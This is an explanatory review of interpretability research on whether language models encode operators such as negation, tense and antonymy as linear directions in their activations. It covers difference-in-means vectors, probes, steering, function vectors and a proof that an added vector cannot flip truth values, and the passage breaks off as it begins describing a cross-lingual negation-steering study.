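# Whether language models represent negation, tense, modality and other operators as linear directions

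## What it means for a word like "not" to be a direction

Interpretability research tries to find out what the numbers inside a language model represent. One of its better-supported findings is that many ordinary concepts correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal states, which has thousands of dimensions. How far a state lies along one direction shows whether a text is in French, and another direction shows whether a film review is favourable. An operator is a word or ending that changes the meaning of what it attaches to, such as "not", "might", "and", "more than" or the past-tense "-ed". Operators are a harder case because it is far from obvious that a direction can change meaning in this way, rather than just mark a property of the text.

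### Inside a language model

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The door is not open" is about five tokens. A rarer word can take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model, an activation has 4,096 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space.

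Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and only forwards: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. In "The door is not open", the activation at "open" can therefore take up information from "not", whereas the activation at "door" is the same with or without the negation. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear transformation. Both parts add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

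$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation coming in, $h_\ell$ the activation going out, and $h'_\ell$ the sum once attention has added its share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

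Attention and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so it is natural to look for directions there, but the computation as a whole is not linear. Each block's output depends in a complicated way on what the stream already contains, which makes it difficult to treat a word like "not" as a direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea predates current models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector represented gender. How widely such patterns held depended a lot on the test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, another early set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of analogies but under 30% of a larger one.

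In its modern form, the hypothesis is that a direction φ in activation space can stand for a concept. The projection φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding φ to h pushes the output towards that concept. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong version covers all of them. One counterexample to the strong version is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

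*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the formal version that later work usually cites. It identifies three senses in which people use "linear". In the subspace sense, the differences between paired words (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a weighted sum of the activation's components gives the probability that the concept is present. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes that concept without changing others.

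Park and colleagues then proved that the readings connect. In their set-up a context x has a vector λ(x), its final activation, every word y has an output vector γ(y), and the probability of y after x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Suppose that γ(queen) − γ(king), and the same difference for every other male–female pair, is a positive multiple of one vector γ̄. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma$$

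with α a positive number that may differ from pair to pair. The normalising constant cancels, and what remains is a linear measurement of the context. A companion theorem covers intervention: adding a suitable vector to λ(x) raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without touching concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as the choice between French and English.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, and the differences between paired words pointed in similar directions for every concept except thing to part (bus, seats). Several of the concepts are close to operators, including the past tense (accept, accepted; 47 pairs), the comparative (bad, worse; 19 pairs) and the prefix "un-" (able, unable; only 5 pairs).

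A direction from "able" to "unable" seems to answer only a narrower question, because "unable" is its own vocabulary entry. The direction relates two separate words and doesn't show what happens inside a model when "not" modifies "open" in a sentence. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that the framework needs pairs of single tokens, which many concepts don't have. For example, no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They instead use differences between activations for whole prompts. The framework's theorems also cover only the last layer, while Lee and colleagues point out that experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in middle layers, which nobody has yet explained.

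The version that matters for operators, and that later sections test, is therefore weak and local. Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the set of sentences. It should also separate formation (a linear readout can recover the feature there) from use (the model's later computation draws on it). The choice of feature can determine whether a representation looks linear. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. "This sentence contains a negation" and "this sentence is false" are likewise different features, so finding a direction for one is no evidence of a direction for the other.

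### The methods, tried on a door

Most studies of operators begin with matched sentences. The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on one class minus the average on the other, which for N matched pairs comes to

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

One takes the activations at the token "open" in "The door is not open" and "The door is open", from the same layer, and subtracts one from the other. Most of what the sentences share, such as the English language and the present tense, should cancel. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, average these differences over 150 such pairs in each language to remove anything specific to doors. But averaging can also remove any part of the effect of "not" that changes from sentence to sentence.

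A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum, w·h + c. Training on labelled sentences adjusts the weights until the score is positive for "The door is not open" and negative for "The door is open". Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that w and v are different kinds of vector, even though they are lists of the same length. If one stretches an axis of the activation space by a factor of two, the entry of v along that axis doubles, while the entry of w has to halve to give the same score. They describe a constant displacement, a linear readout and a sum of features as different mathematical objects, and the hypothesis as a family of claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model storing features linearly and a linear readout being able to recover them.

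Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the model's activations h while it runs, so h becomes h + αv. If the task is to translate "The door is open" into French, a working negation vector would change the output from "La porte est ouverte" to "La porte n'est pas ouverte". A negative α should remove the negation from "The door is not open".

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled pairs. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

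$$h \approx c + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction for feature f, $z_f$ is its strength, and most strengths are zero for any given input. In the door sentences, one would look for a feature that is active at "not", or at "open" when "not" comes before it, but inactive throughout "The door is open". One can then use its direction to steer the model.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can save the activation at "open" in "The door is not open" and use it to replace the activation at the same word and layer in a run on "The door is open". If the model then continues as though the door were shut, the copied activation carried the information that changed the output. This method shows where the information is but not what form it takes, because a full patch replaces every number in the activation.

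The logit lens applies the unembedding step to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens closest to it. If "closed" or "shut" ranked high at the end of "The door is not open", that would suggest the model had represented the meaning of "not open" and not just the word "not". The method is rough, and Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers can overwrite a top-ranked token and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

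### Why "not" is unlike an ordinary concept

Much of what interpretability has explained so far involves adding up separate pieces of evidence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute independently to the answer "Italy", and a model can sum their contributions. This doesn't work for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Amphibian" makes answers like "frog" more likely, but "not" can attach to any concept, so it doesn't make any particular answer more likely. Adding its contribution to that of "amphibian" therefore doesn't help the model answer with a mammal.

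The effect of "not" depends on the word it negates. A door that is "not open" is shut and one that is "not closed" is open, while "not green" tells us nothing about whether anyone can walk through. A direction for French is simpler, because it can favour French words whatever the text is about. A direction for "not" may well exist and still represent only that there is a negation nearby.

### Readable, steerable, operation as a shift

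People who speak of "a negation direction" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

An operator is readable if position along a direction distinguishes sentences with its marker (the visible "not" or "-ed") from sentences without it. The evidence is a probe's accuracy on sentences whose verbs and adjectives did not occur in its training data. A later token makes a better test than "not" itself, where the probe only has to detect the word. Nguyen and colleagues use activations from the negated verb or the last token of the sentence. Even a perfect probe shows only that the model forms the distinction, which it may never use.

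An operator is steerable if adding the direction changes the output as the operator would. A few striking examples are not enough to show this, since a large enough push will disrupt almost any model. Nguyen and colleagues count a steered translation as a success only if the negation appears or disappears as intended, the text is in the right language, it does not become repetitive, and the rest of the content is preserved. They exclude sentences whose negation the model got wrong without steering, and they compare their vectors with random ones. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses a graded measure, the slope of the line relating steering strength to the difference between the logits of the wanted and unwanted answers.

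Directions that are easier to read from a model's activations also tend to be easier to steer with. Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 between that slope and how cleanly the two classes of activations separate. This doesn't establish causation, and none of the datasets was about operators. Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is the only representation of a behaviour, or a complete one, as Barez and colleagues point out for the refusal of harmful requests. The choice of task matters too. A model can translate "not" into French without inferring that the door is shut, so asking whether someone could walk straight through it is a harder test.

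The strongest claim is that the operation is a shift, meaning that adding a vector is enough to apply the operator. If so, the result of the negation (a shut door) must be present in the activation as soon as the vector is added, before later layers process it, and the same vector must work for every sentence. The evidence must therefore concern the result and not the marker, and it should include sentences that the operator changes in opposite ways. It also helps to disable the later components that could combine "not" with "open". If the vector's effect then disappears, the vector was only a cue.

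In a toy model, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if there is a negation and 0 if there is none, and the second is +1 for an open door and −1 for a closed one. By a middle layer, the model has registered "not", but it does not combine the negation with the adjective until a later layer.

| Sentence | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open | (0, +1) | (0, +1) |
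| The door is not open | (1, +1) | (1, −1) |
| The door is closed | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| The door is not closed | (1, −1) | (1, +1) |

In the middle layer, the difference-in-means vector is (1, 0). A probe along it separates negated from affirmative sentences without error, so negation is readable. Adding it to the activation for "The door is open" gives (1, +1), which is exactly the activation for "The door is not open". The later layers then flip the door coordinate to −1 and the model goes on to describe a shut door, so negation is also steerable. But adding the vector leaves the door coordinate at +1, and the later layers flip it by multiplication.

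Building the vector from the later layer, where the flip has already happened, doesn't help either. There "not" changes the representation of the open door by (1, −2) and that of the closed door by (1, +2). The average is again (1, 0), which marks negation but leaves the open/closed coordinate unchanged. No other vector would do better, because adding a vector shifts both representations by the same amount, and flipping them requires shifts in opposite directions.

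## What adding a vector can and cannot do

In the toy model of the door, no vector could apply "not" if the open/closed coordinate had to flip. This obstacle is general, and we can show it with a single number.

### Why a shift cannot flip

If we code true statements as +1 and false ones as −1, negating "Paris is in France" should move it from +1 to −1, which means adding −2. Negating "Paris is in Spain" should move it from −1 to +1, which means adding +2. No single number works for both, and a model that always added −2 would put the negation of the false sentence at −3. Double negation would fail too, because negating "Paris is in France" twice should return it to +1, but adding −2 twice gives −3. Multiplying by −1 handles all of these cases, because it swaps +1 and −1 and undoes itself when repeated.

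Adding a fixed vector v cannot both take an activation x to its opposite y and take y back to x, however many dimensions the space has. This would require x + v = y and y + v = x. Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v is zero and x and y are the same point. Changing how truth values are encoded doesn't help either. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not" turns a truth value t into 1 − t, which still requires multiplying t by −1 before adding 1.

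Averaging can hide the problem. Suppose someone builds a difference-in-means vector from pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, and a fraction p of the affirmative ones are true. Along the truth coordinate, negation moves the true sentences by −2 and the false ones by +2, for an average of −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p. If half the sentences are true, the average is zero, as in the doors example. If 80% are true, the average is −1.2, and the vector seems to represent negation when it actually represents falsehood, because most of the chosen sentences were true. Adding it to a false affirmative sentence moves that sentence further toward falsehood, even though negating the sentence would make it true.

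Other operators could still be shifts. The past tense turns "open" into "opened" but doesn't turn "opened" back into "open", so a past-tense vector never has to reverse the change it makes. The same goes for "big" and "bigger". The argument applies only where one operation has to move different inputs in opposite directions, as "not" does with true and false sentences and "the opposite of" does with "hot" and "cold".

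### Setting a flag

A model can avoid this obstacle by storing negation separately from the statement it negates. Polarity has its own coordinate q, which is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The base truth b is +1 if the sentence would be true with any negation removed and −1 if it would be false. The truth of the sentence is t = b × q. For "Paris is not in Spain", b is −1 and q is −1, so t is +1.

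Now one shift serves every affirmative sentence. Adding (0, −2) to the pair (b, q) takes (+1, +1) to (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) to (−1, −1), which are exactly the states of the two negated sentences. The catch is that neither coordinate holds t, and no linear probe can extract it from the pair. Suppose that w₁b + w₂q + c had the sign of t in all four states. Then

$$\text{true sentences:}\quad w_1+w_2+c>0 \ \text{ and } -w_1-w_2+c>0, \ \text{ so } c>0$$
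$$\text{false sentences:}\quad w_1-w_2+c<0 \ \text{ and } -w_1+w_2+c<0, \ \text{ so } c<0$$

and c cannot be both positive and negative. Neural network researchers have known this as the exclusive-or problem since the 1960s.

A nonlinear layer needs very little to solve it. For the four states,

$$t = \frac{|b+q| - |b-q|}{2}$$

because b + q is ±2 when the two agree and 0 when they differ, and b − q is the other way round. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Four such units therefore compute t:

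| b | q | ReLU(b+q) | ReLU(−b−q) | ReLU(b−q) | ReLU(q−b) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The last column is half the sum of the first two units minus half the sum of the other two. A language model's MLP blocks contain thousands of comparable units. Most use smoother functions than ReLU, and those in the Llama models also multiply pairs of signals directly, so they can easily compute a product of this kind.

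Adding (0, −2) before the four units reverses t for every affirmative sentence. As in the door model, the vector has only set a flag, and the units have done the negating. Adding the same vector after the units have written t changes q and leaves t alone. So a vector that works in early or middle layers and stops working in late ones is probably a flag. (Once a later layer has written t to a coordinate of its own, a probe can of course read it there, and a later section covers the directions for polarity and truth that researchers have measured.)

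The effect also depends on the size of the added vector. Adding (0, −2α) to an affirmative sentence gives t = b(1 − 2α) for α between 0 and 1, so at α = 1/2 the sentence is neither true nor false. Above α = 1, t stays at −b. For example, α = 2 takes q to −3, and for a true base sentence the formula gives (|−2| − |4|)/2 = −1, the same as at α = 1. Adding the full vector a second time therefore doesn't cancel the negation, though real sentences with two negations may give a model other cues.

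### Operators as matrices

Multiplying a vector by −1 is the simplest case of multiplying it by a matrix. The change a matrix makes depends on the vector it multiplies, whereas adding a fixed vector changes every input by the same amount. Several people working on logic and word meaning proposed representing operators as matrices before transformers existed.

The cleanest version is vector logic, which Mizraji (2015) sets out in *Differential and Integral Calculus for Logical Operations*. True and false are two perpendicular vectors of length one, s and n (for the Spanish *sí* and *no*). Negation is the matrix N = nsᵀ + snᵀ. With s = (1, 0) and n = (0, 1), that is

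$$N=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Ns=n,\qquad Nn=s,\qquad N^2=I$$

so negating twice restores the original. The matrices also accept uncertain statements. If a statement is 0.7 true, its negation is 0.3 true. "And" needs two inputs, and Mizraji first forms their Kronecker product, a longer vector that holds every entry of one input times every entry of the other. A second matrix then returns "true" only if both inputs were true. The multiplication of one input by the other is essential here, because no sum of two separately transformed inputs gives exactly this result.

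Vector logic covers only truth values. In a space with more dimensions, N deletes everything outside the span of s and n, so negating a sentence about a door would delete the information about the door. Quigley (2024) proved in *A Vector Logic for Extensional Formal Semantics* that vector spaces can reproduce a standard logical theory of sentence meaning, including functions and relations. The proof doesn't establish whether trained networks represent meaning this way.

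Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, wanted a negation that keeps the rest of the meaning. A car that is not blue is still a car, and "not blue" still concerns colour. They therefore divided a word's vector into a domain part d (colour) and a value part v (blue), and let "not" act on the value alone:

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\\ v\end{pmatrix}\ \rightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix} d\\ -\mu v\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0<\mu<1$$

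The factor μ makes negation weaker than a full reversal, to reflect that "not bad" is less positive than "good". If "bad" has the value −1 and μ is 0.5, then "not bad" has the value +0.5 and "not not bad" has the value −0.25, which is much milder than "bad". Two negations cancel exactly in Mizraji's logic, but this weaker negation is arguably closer to how people talk.

Hermann and colleagues then considered how to represent "not" in a model that gives each word both a vector and a matrix. They argued that its vector has to be zero, so that "not" adds nothing and only transforms other words through its matrix. This is the opposite extreme from a negation direction. The requirement conflicted with an existing model of this type, from which they had removed the nonlinear step. In that model, a phrase's matrix was the sum of its words' matrices. For "not blue" to behave like "blue" in a larger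 phrase, the matrix for "not" had to be zero, but a zero matrix couldn't negate anything. They fixed this by giving each word an extra number that controls how much its matrix carries over into the larger phrase, and setting that number to zero for "not". The paper is a proposal without experiments.

Another approach treats negation as removing part of a vector. Widdows and Peters suggested in 2003 that "a NOT b" should be the part of a's vector that is perpendicular to b, as Lewis (2020) recounts in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*. For b of length one, that is a − (a·b)b, so if a is (0.8, 0.6) and b is (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.6). This suits a search engine, where someone might want pages about rock but not about music, but it is less convincing as an account of "not". Removing b a second time changes nothing, so double negation doesn't cancel. Lewis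 also objects that a word is then a vector while its negation is a whole subspace, which makes them different kinds of thing. Lewis instead represents words as matrices and defines "not dog" as the identity matrix minus the matrix for "dog", so applying "not" twice returns "dog". But "not dog" then covers everything perpendicular to "dog", including teapots, whereas people who say "that's not a dog" usually have some other animal in mind.

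All of these are designs, but Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for a negation matrix in a network that nobody had designed to have one (*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*). They trained two small networks to play a guessing game. The speaker saw up to 20 objects, some of them marked as targets, and sent a message of 64 numbers. The listener saw the objects and the message and had to pick out the targets. Neither network saw any human language during training.

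Andreas and Klein worked out what a message meant by giving it to the listener along with many other sets of objects and recording which objects the listener picked. They treated the message as meaning the same as a human description, such as "all the green objects", if the picks for both matched. They then collected pairs of messages in which one meant the negation of the other, and fitted a single matrix to turn the first into the second. On new messages, the listener's response to the transformed message agreed with the logical negation for 97% of individual objects, where guessing would give 50%. The response agreed on every object in every test set for 45% of the messages. In a two-dimensional plot, negation looked roughly like a reflection through a central point, which is what multiplying by −1 does.

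For "or" and "and", a fitted matrix matched 92% and 90% of objects but only 19% and 37% of messages in full. Andreas and Klein's formula transformed the two messages separately and added the results, without multiplying them together, which may partly explain the poor matches. The negation result is good evidence that a network can learn to represent "not" as a matrix without being explicitly trained to. But they compared their matrix only with random guessing and with a listener that picks exact copies of the original targets, not with the best possible shift. They also left open what happens when several operations are applied in a row, and their networks were far simpler than a language model.

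### Tense and comparison as offsets

The impossibility argument doesn't apply to past tense and comparison, which were among the earliest successes of vector arithmetic. Besides "king" and "queen", the 2013 tests by Mikolov and colleagues included pairs such as "big" and "bigger" or "jumping" and "jumped". If the offset from "big" to "bigger" is a fixed vector, adding it to "small" should give "smaller".

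Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) repeated these tests on a modern model, Llama-2-7b, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They put each word after a fixed phrase, took its activation at one layer and checked whether, for example, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" came closest to "Beijing". This worked 47% of the time with raw activations and 80% of the time when they first multiplied the activations by the weights of attention heads that copy the meanings of words. For grammatical changes that affect spelling, such as "code" to "coding", a different set of heads, which copy exact tokens, gave the best results. So an offset from "jumping" to "jumped" may reflect a change of ending and carry little information about past time. For comparatives, neither set of heads did better than all the heads together.

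Feucht and colleagues didn't expect vector offsets to work for pairs of opposites such as "possible" and "impossible", since the same offset would have to turn each word into the other. They are right if one vector has to work in both directions. A vector that only adds "im-" or "un-" avoids the problem because, like one that adds an ending, it only has to work in one direction.

There is a simple reason why tense can work as a shift even at the last layer, where no nonlinear computation remains apart from a final rescaling. In the framework of Park and colleagues, adding v to the final activation changes the log-odds of "opened" over "open" by

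$$v\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{opened})-\gamma(\text{open})\big)$$

They found that the differences between the vectors for past and present forms point in similar directions across verbs. Adding one vector can therefore favour every past form over its present form, while the context determines which verb appears. No single vector v can do the same for opposites. It would have to favour "cold" over "hot" after "The opposite of hot is", and "hot" over "cold" after "The opposite of cold is", but v·(γ(cold) − γ(hot)) has the same sign in both contexts.

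In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found shifts of this kind inside GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers. They applied the logit lens while the model named the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, then changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19 because of the output of that layer's MLP block. When they added the same output to an activation that represented "China", the result was "Beijing".

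They extracted a past-tense vector in the same way from a prompt like "Today I abolish. Yesterday I". They tested it on nonsense text made of three random words and a verb repeated several times, which leads the model to repeat the verb and gives no cue for the past tense. They then replaced the outputs of the MLP blocks in the last six or so layers with the vector. In the model's ranking, the correct past form rose on average to third place, from about seventh for regular verbs and about sixth for irregular ones. It reached first place in 7.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for capital cities and 53.5% for a vector that capitalised words.

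This is about the closest the literature comes to showing an operation as a shift. The replacement switched off the late MLP blocks that might otherwise have produced the past tense, and the vector still moved the answer in the right direction, though not very far, for both "went" and "opened". The past-tense effect was even weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. Merullo and colleagues tested six other relations and found the pattern only where each input has a single output and no two inputs share one. For instance, it appeared for "able" and "unable", but not for countries and their languages.

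### Vectors that trigger an operation

The toy model showed that an added vector can also produce opposites by causing later layers to compute them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes vectors that appear to do this. The paper starts from in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model continues with "light" although no instruction mentions opposites, so some part of its activations must represent the task.

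To isolate it, they worked with individual attention heads, of which GPT-J has 448:

1. They ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. In these runs they replaced one head's output with its average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
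4. They averaged this rise over 18 tasks and selected the ten heads with the largest effect.
5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of those ten heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the model. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words that the model could already handle when given ten examples, so they measure how well the vector triggers an existing ability. In GPT-J, the antonym vector reached 48.2% accuracy and the past-tense vector only 19.7%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

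So the operation that a shift cannot perform worked better than the one it can, which already suggests that function vectors are more than offsets. Todd and colleagues make the case in several ways. They apply the impossibility argument to antonyms and extend it to longer cycles. A vector for "next item" turned "Sunday" into "Monday", "December" into "January" and "z" into "a". If it were an offset between days of the week, seven additions would have to lead back to the start, so 7v would be zero. (A rotation by a seventh of a turn would do it, but a rotation is a matrix.)

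The depth at which function vectors work is also consistent with their acting as a flag. They were most effective in early and middle layers, and their effect dropped to nearly zero about two-thirds of the way through the model. An offset that acted directly on the output should still work in the last layers, as the vectors of Merullo and colleagues do. However, activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length has less effect late in the model. That might explain a gradual decline, but hardly such a sharp drop.

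The words that the antonym vector promotes also depend on the input word. With "static" as the input, adding the vector raised the log-probability of "evolving" by 4.0 and that of "dynamic" by 3.7. Unembedding the vector itself ranks words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "destroy" highest, but adding it raised these words much less, with "counterpart" rising by only 0.4. A shift at the last layer would favour the same words whatever the input, so earlier layers must have combined the vector with "static".

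The past-tense vector looks more like an ordinary offset, because its top words are past forms such as "received", "changed" and "killed". Todd and colleagues tested whether a vector's top words fully explain its effect by constructing new vectors with the same top 100 words in the same proportions. Accuracy fell to 4.4% for the past tense and 4.8% for antonyms. Vectors that matched the originals across the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens did better, at 6.8% for the past tense and 39.6% for antonyms. This second test is hard to interpret because 50,000 scores nearly determine a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the new vector may have been a near copy of the original.

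Function vectors can also combine, up to a point. Todd and colleagues gave models a list of words and asked for something about the last one, such as its opposite. They built a vector for this out of vectors for simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last, opposite}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, opposite}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

The table compares this sum with ten examples in the prompt and with a function vector extracted from the combined task itself.

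| Task on the last word | Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | GPT-J | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Opposite | Llama 2 70B | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| Past tense | GPT-J | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Past tense | Llama 2 70B | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Capital city | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capital city | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |

The sums did at least as well as the extracted vectors here, except on translation into French in GPT-J, where the sum scored 6% and the extracted vector 16%. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works because different parts of the model choose the word and transform it. Combining these two steps is much easier than applying one operator to the output of another. A harder test would transform a word twice, as in one of the tasks of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), where the model has to give the Spanish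 for the opposite of "bogus" (*auténtico*).

### What later work changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed that function vectors steer models, but have also found that their composition is more complex than earlier work suggested. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some function-vector heads in three Pythia models supported the correct answer ("writers"), while others suppressed it ("cancellers"). Because these effects oppose each other, a sum over heads can be small even when the individual contributions are large. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting.

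It is also less settled which heads to use than it seemed from the original method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes an alternative that selects the heads whose output on a task differs most from their average output on general text, and sums only those differences. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies another group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that represent tasks in a different form and hardly overlap with the function-vector heads. A model can therefore represent a task such as "give the opposite" in more than one group of heads.

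Steering and reading can also give very different results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares how often a function vector produces the right answer with how often the logit lens finds it. For antonyms in the base version of Mistral, the vector scored 88% and the logit lens 18%. The gap was smaller in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, at 96% and 77%, and similar for past tense, at 100% and 76%. But when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, the logit lens did better in the same Gemma model, scoring 100% to the vector's 36%. Whether the logit lens finds the answer is therefore poor evidence of whether adding the vector will produce it.

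In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of what task vectors contain. Hendel and colleagues described these vectors, which are closely related to those of Todd and colleagues. A task vector is the whole activation at the last arrow of a prompt like "hot → cold, dark →", and it replaces the activation at the arrow in a new prompt. Dong and colleagues argue that it works like a single example that combines all the examples in the prompt. They derived this for simplified transformers without the usual nonlinearities and found similar patterns in real ones.

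If they are right, vector logic shows a limit of task vectors. The negation matrix nsᵀ + snᵀ has two terms, one that turns true into false and one that turns false into true. A single example supplies only one term, so a rule built from it alone would handle half the cases. Dong and colleagues constructed two-way mappings that no such rule can solve, and task vectors failed on them in real language models. Injecting several vectors into a prompt that already had examples improved results across a range of tasks. Antonym vectors work even though antonyms are also a two-way mapping, most likely because the model's weights already contain both halves of the mapping and the vector only has to trigger their use.

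If "opposite" is really a matrix, a matrix might steer better than a vector. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares the two on antonyms, past tense and four other tasks. Its matrices, called conceptors, keep the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrink the others. Results differed by task, and the comparison can't settle much. The search for the best matrix covered 24 combinations of settings at each layer, while the added vector had one fixed strength. The scoring is also a problem, especially for tense, because an answer counted as correct if it began with the first three letters of the expected word, so a model that just repeated "open" would have been marked correct when the expected word was "opened".

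Most of this work concerns antonyms of single words, which are an easier case than "not" in a sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied negation itself in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. They used sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often", and asked the model either to find the negation word ("not") or to identify the part of the sentence it applies to ("call customer service often"). They extracted function vectors and task vectors from ten examples and, like Todd and colleagues, scored the vectors only on sentences that the model could handle with examples in the prompt.

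The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negation word, but between 0% and 50% for identifying what it applies to, depending on the model and the answer format. With ten examples in the prompt, the models found the negation word in 62% and 64% of all sentences, no better than a simple baseline at 65%, so a vector for this task may amount to little more than an instruction to answer "not". The lower figures may partly reflect the difficulty of producing several words in a row, as Yanaka and Yamamoto acknowledge, but a model still has to identify what "not" applies to in order to negate it.

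## Finding a negation direction and using it to add or remove "not"

Translating a negated sentence is easier than identifying what "not" applies to, the task on which Yanaka and Yamamoto's vectors did poorly. To translate, the model only has to detect that a sentence is negative and write a negative sentence in another language. A single vector works very well for this task, which Nguyen and colleagues tested in six open models: three sizes of Gemma 3, two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B.

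The study's four main languages mark negation in different ways. English puts "not" after a word like "is" or "will", French wraps "ne … pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb. Chinese uses 不, which sometimes merges with the next word into a single token. A vector that works for all four is unlikely to depend on one spelling or word order.

### Building and adding the vector

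For each language, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 350 pairs of short sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". Every English sentence contains a form of "be" or a modal verb, because "She does not run" differs from "She runs" by more than the word "not". Nguyen and colleagues used 150 pairs to build the vector, 100 to choose the settings and 100 for the final test. No verb or adjective appeared in more than one of these groups.

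They placed each sentence in a prompt that asked for a translation and recorded activations at two positions, the first token of the negated word ("finish") and the last token of the sentence, usually the full stop. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each position at every layer from 10% to 55% of the way through the model, and kept the combination that steered English best. In every model the best position was the negated word, and the best layer was between 8 and 17. They used the same position and layer for the other languages.

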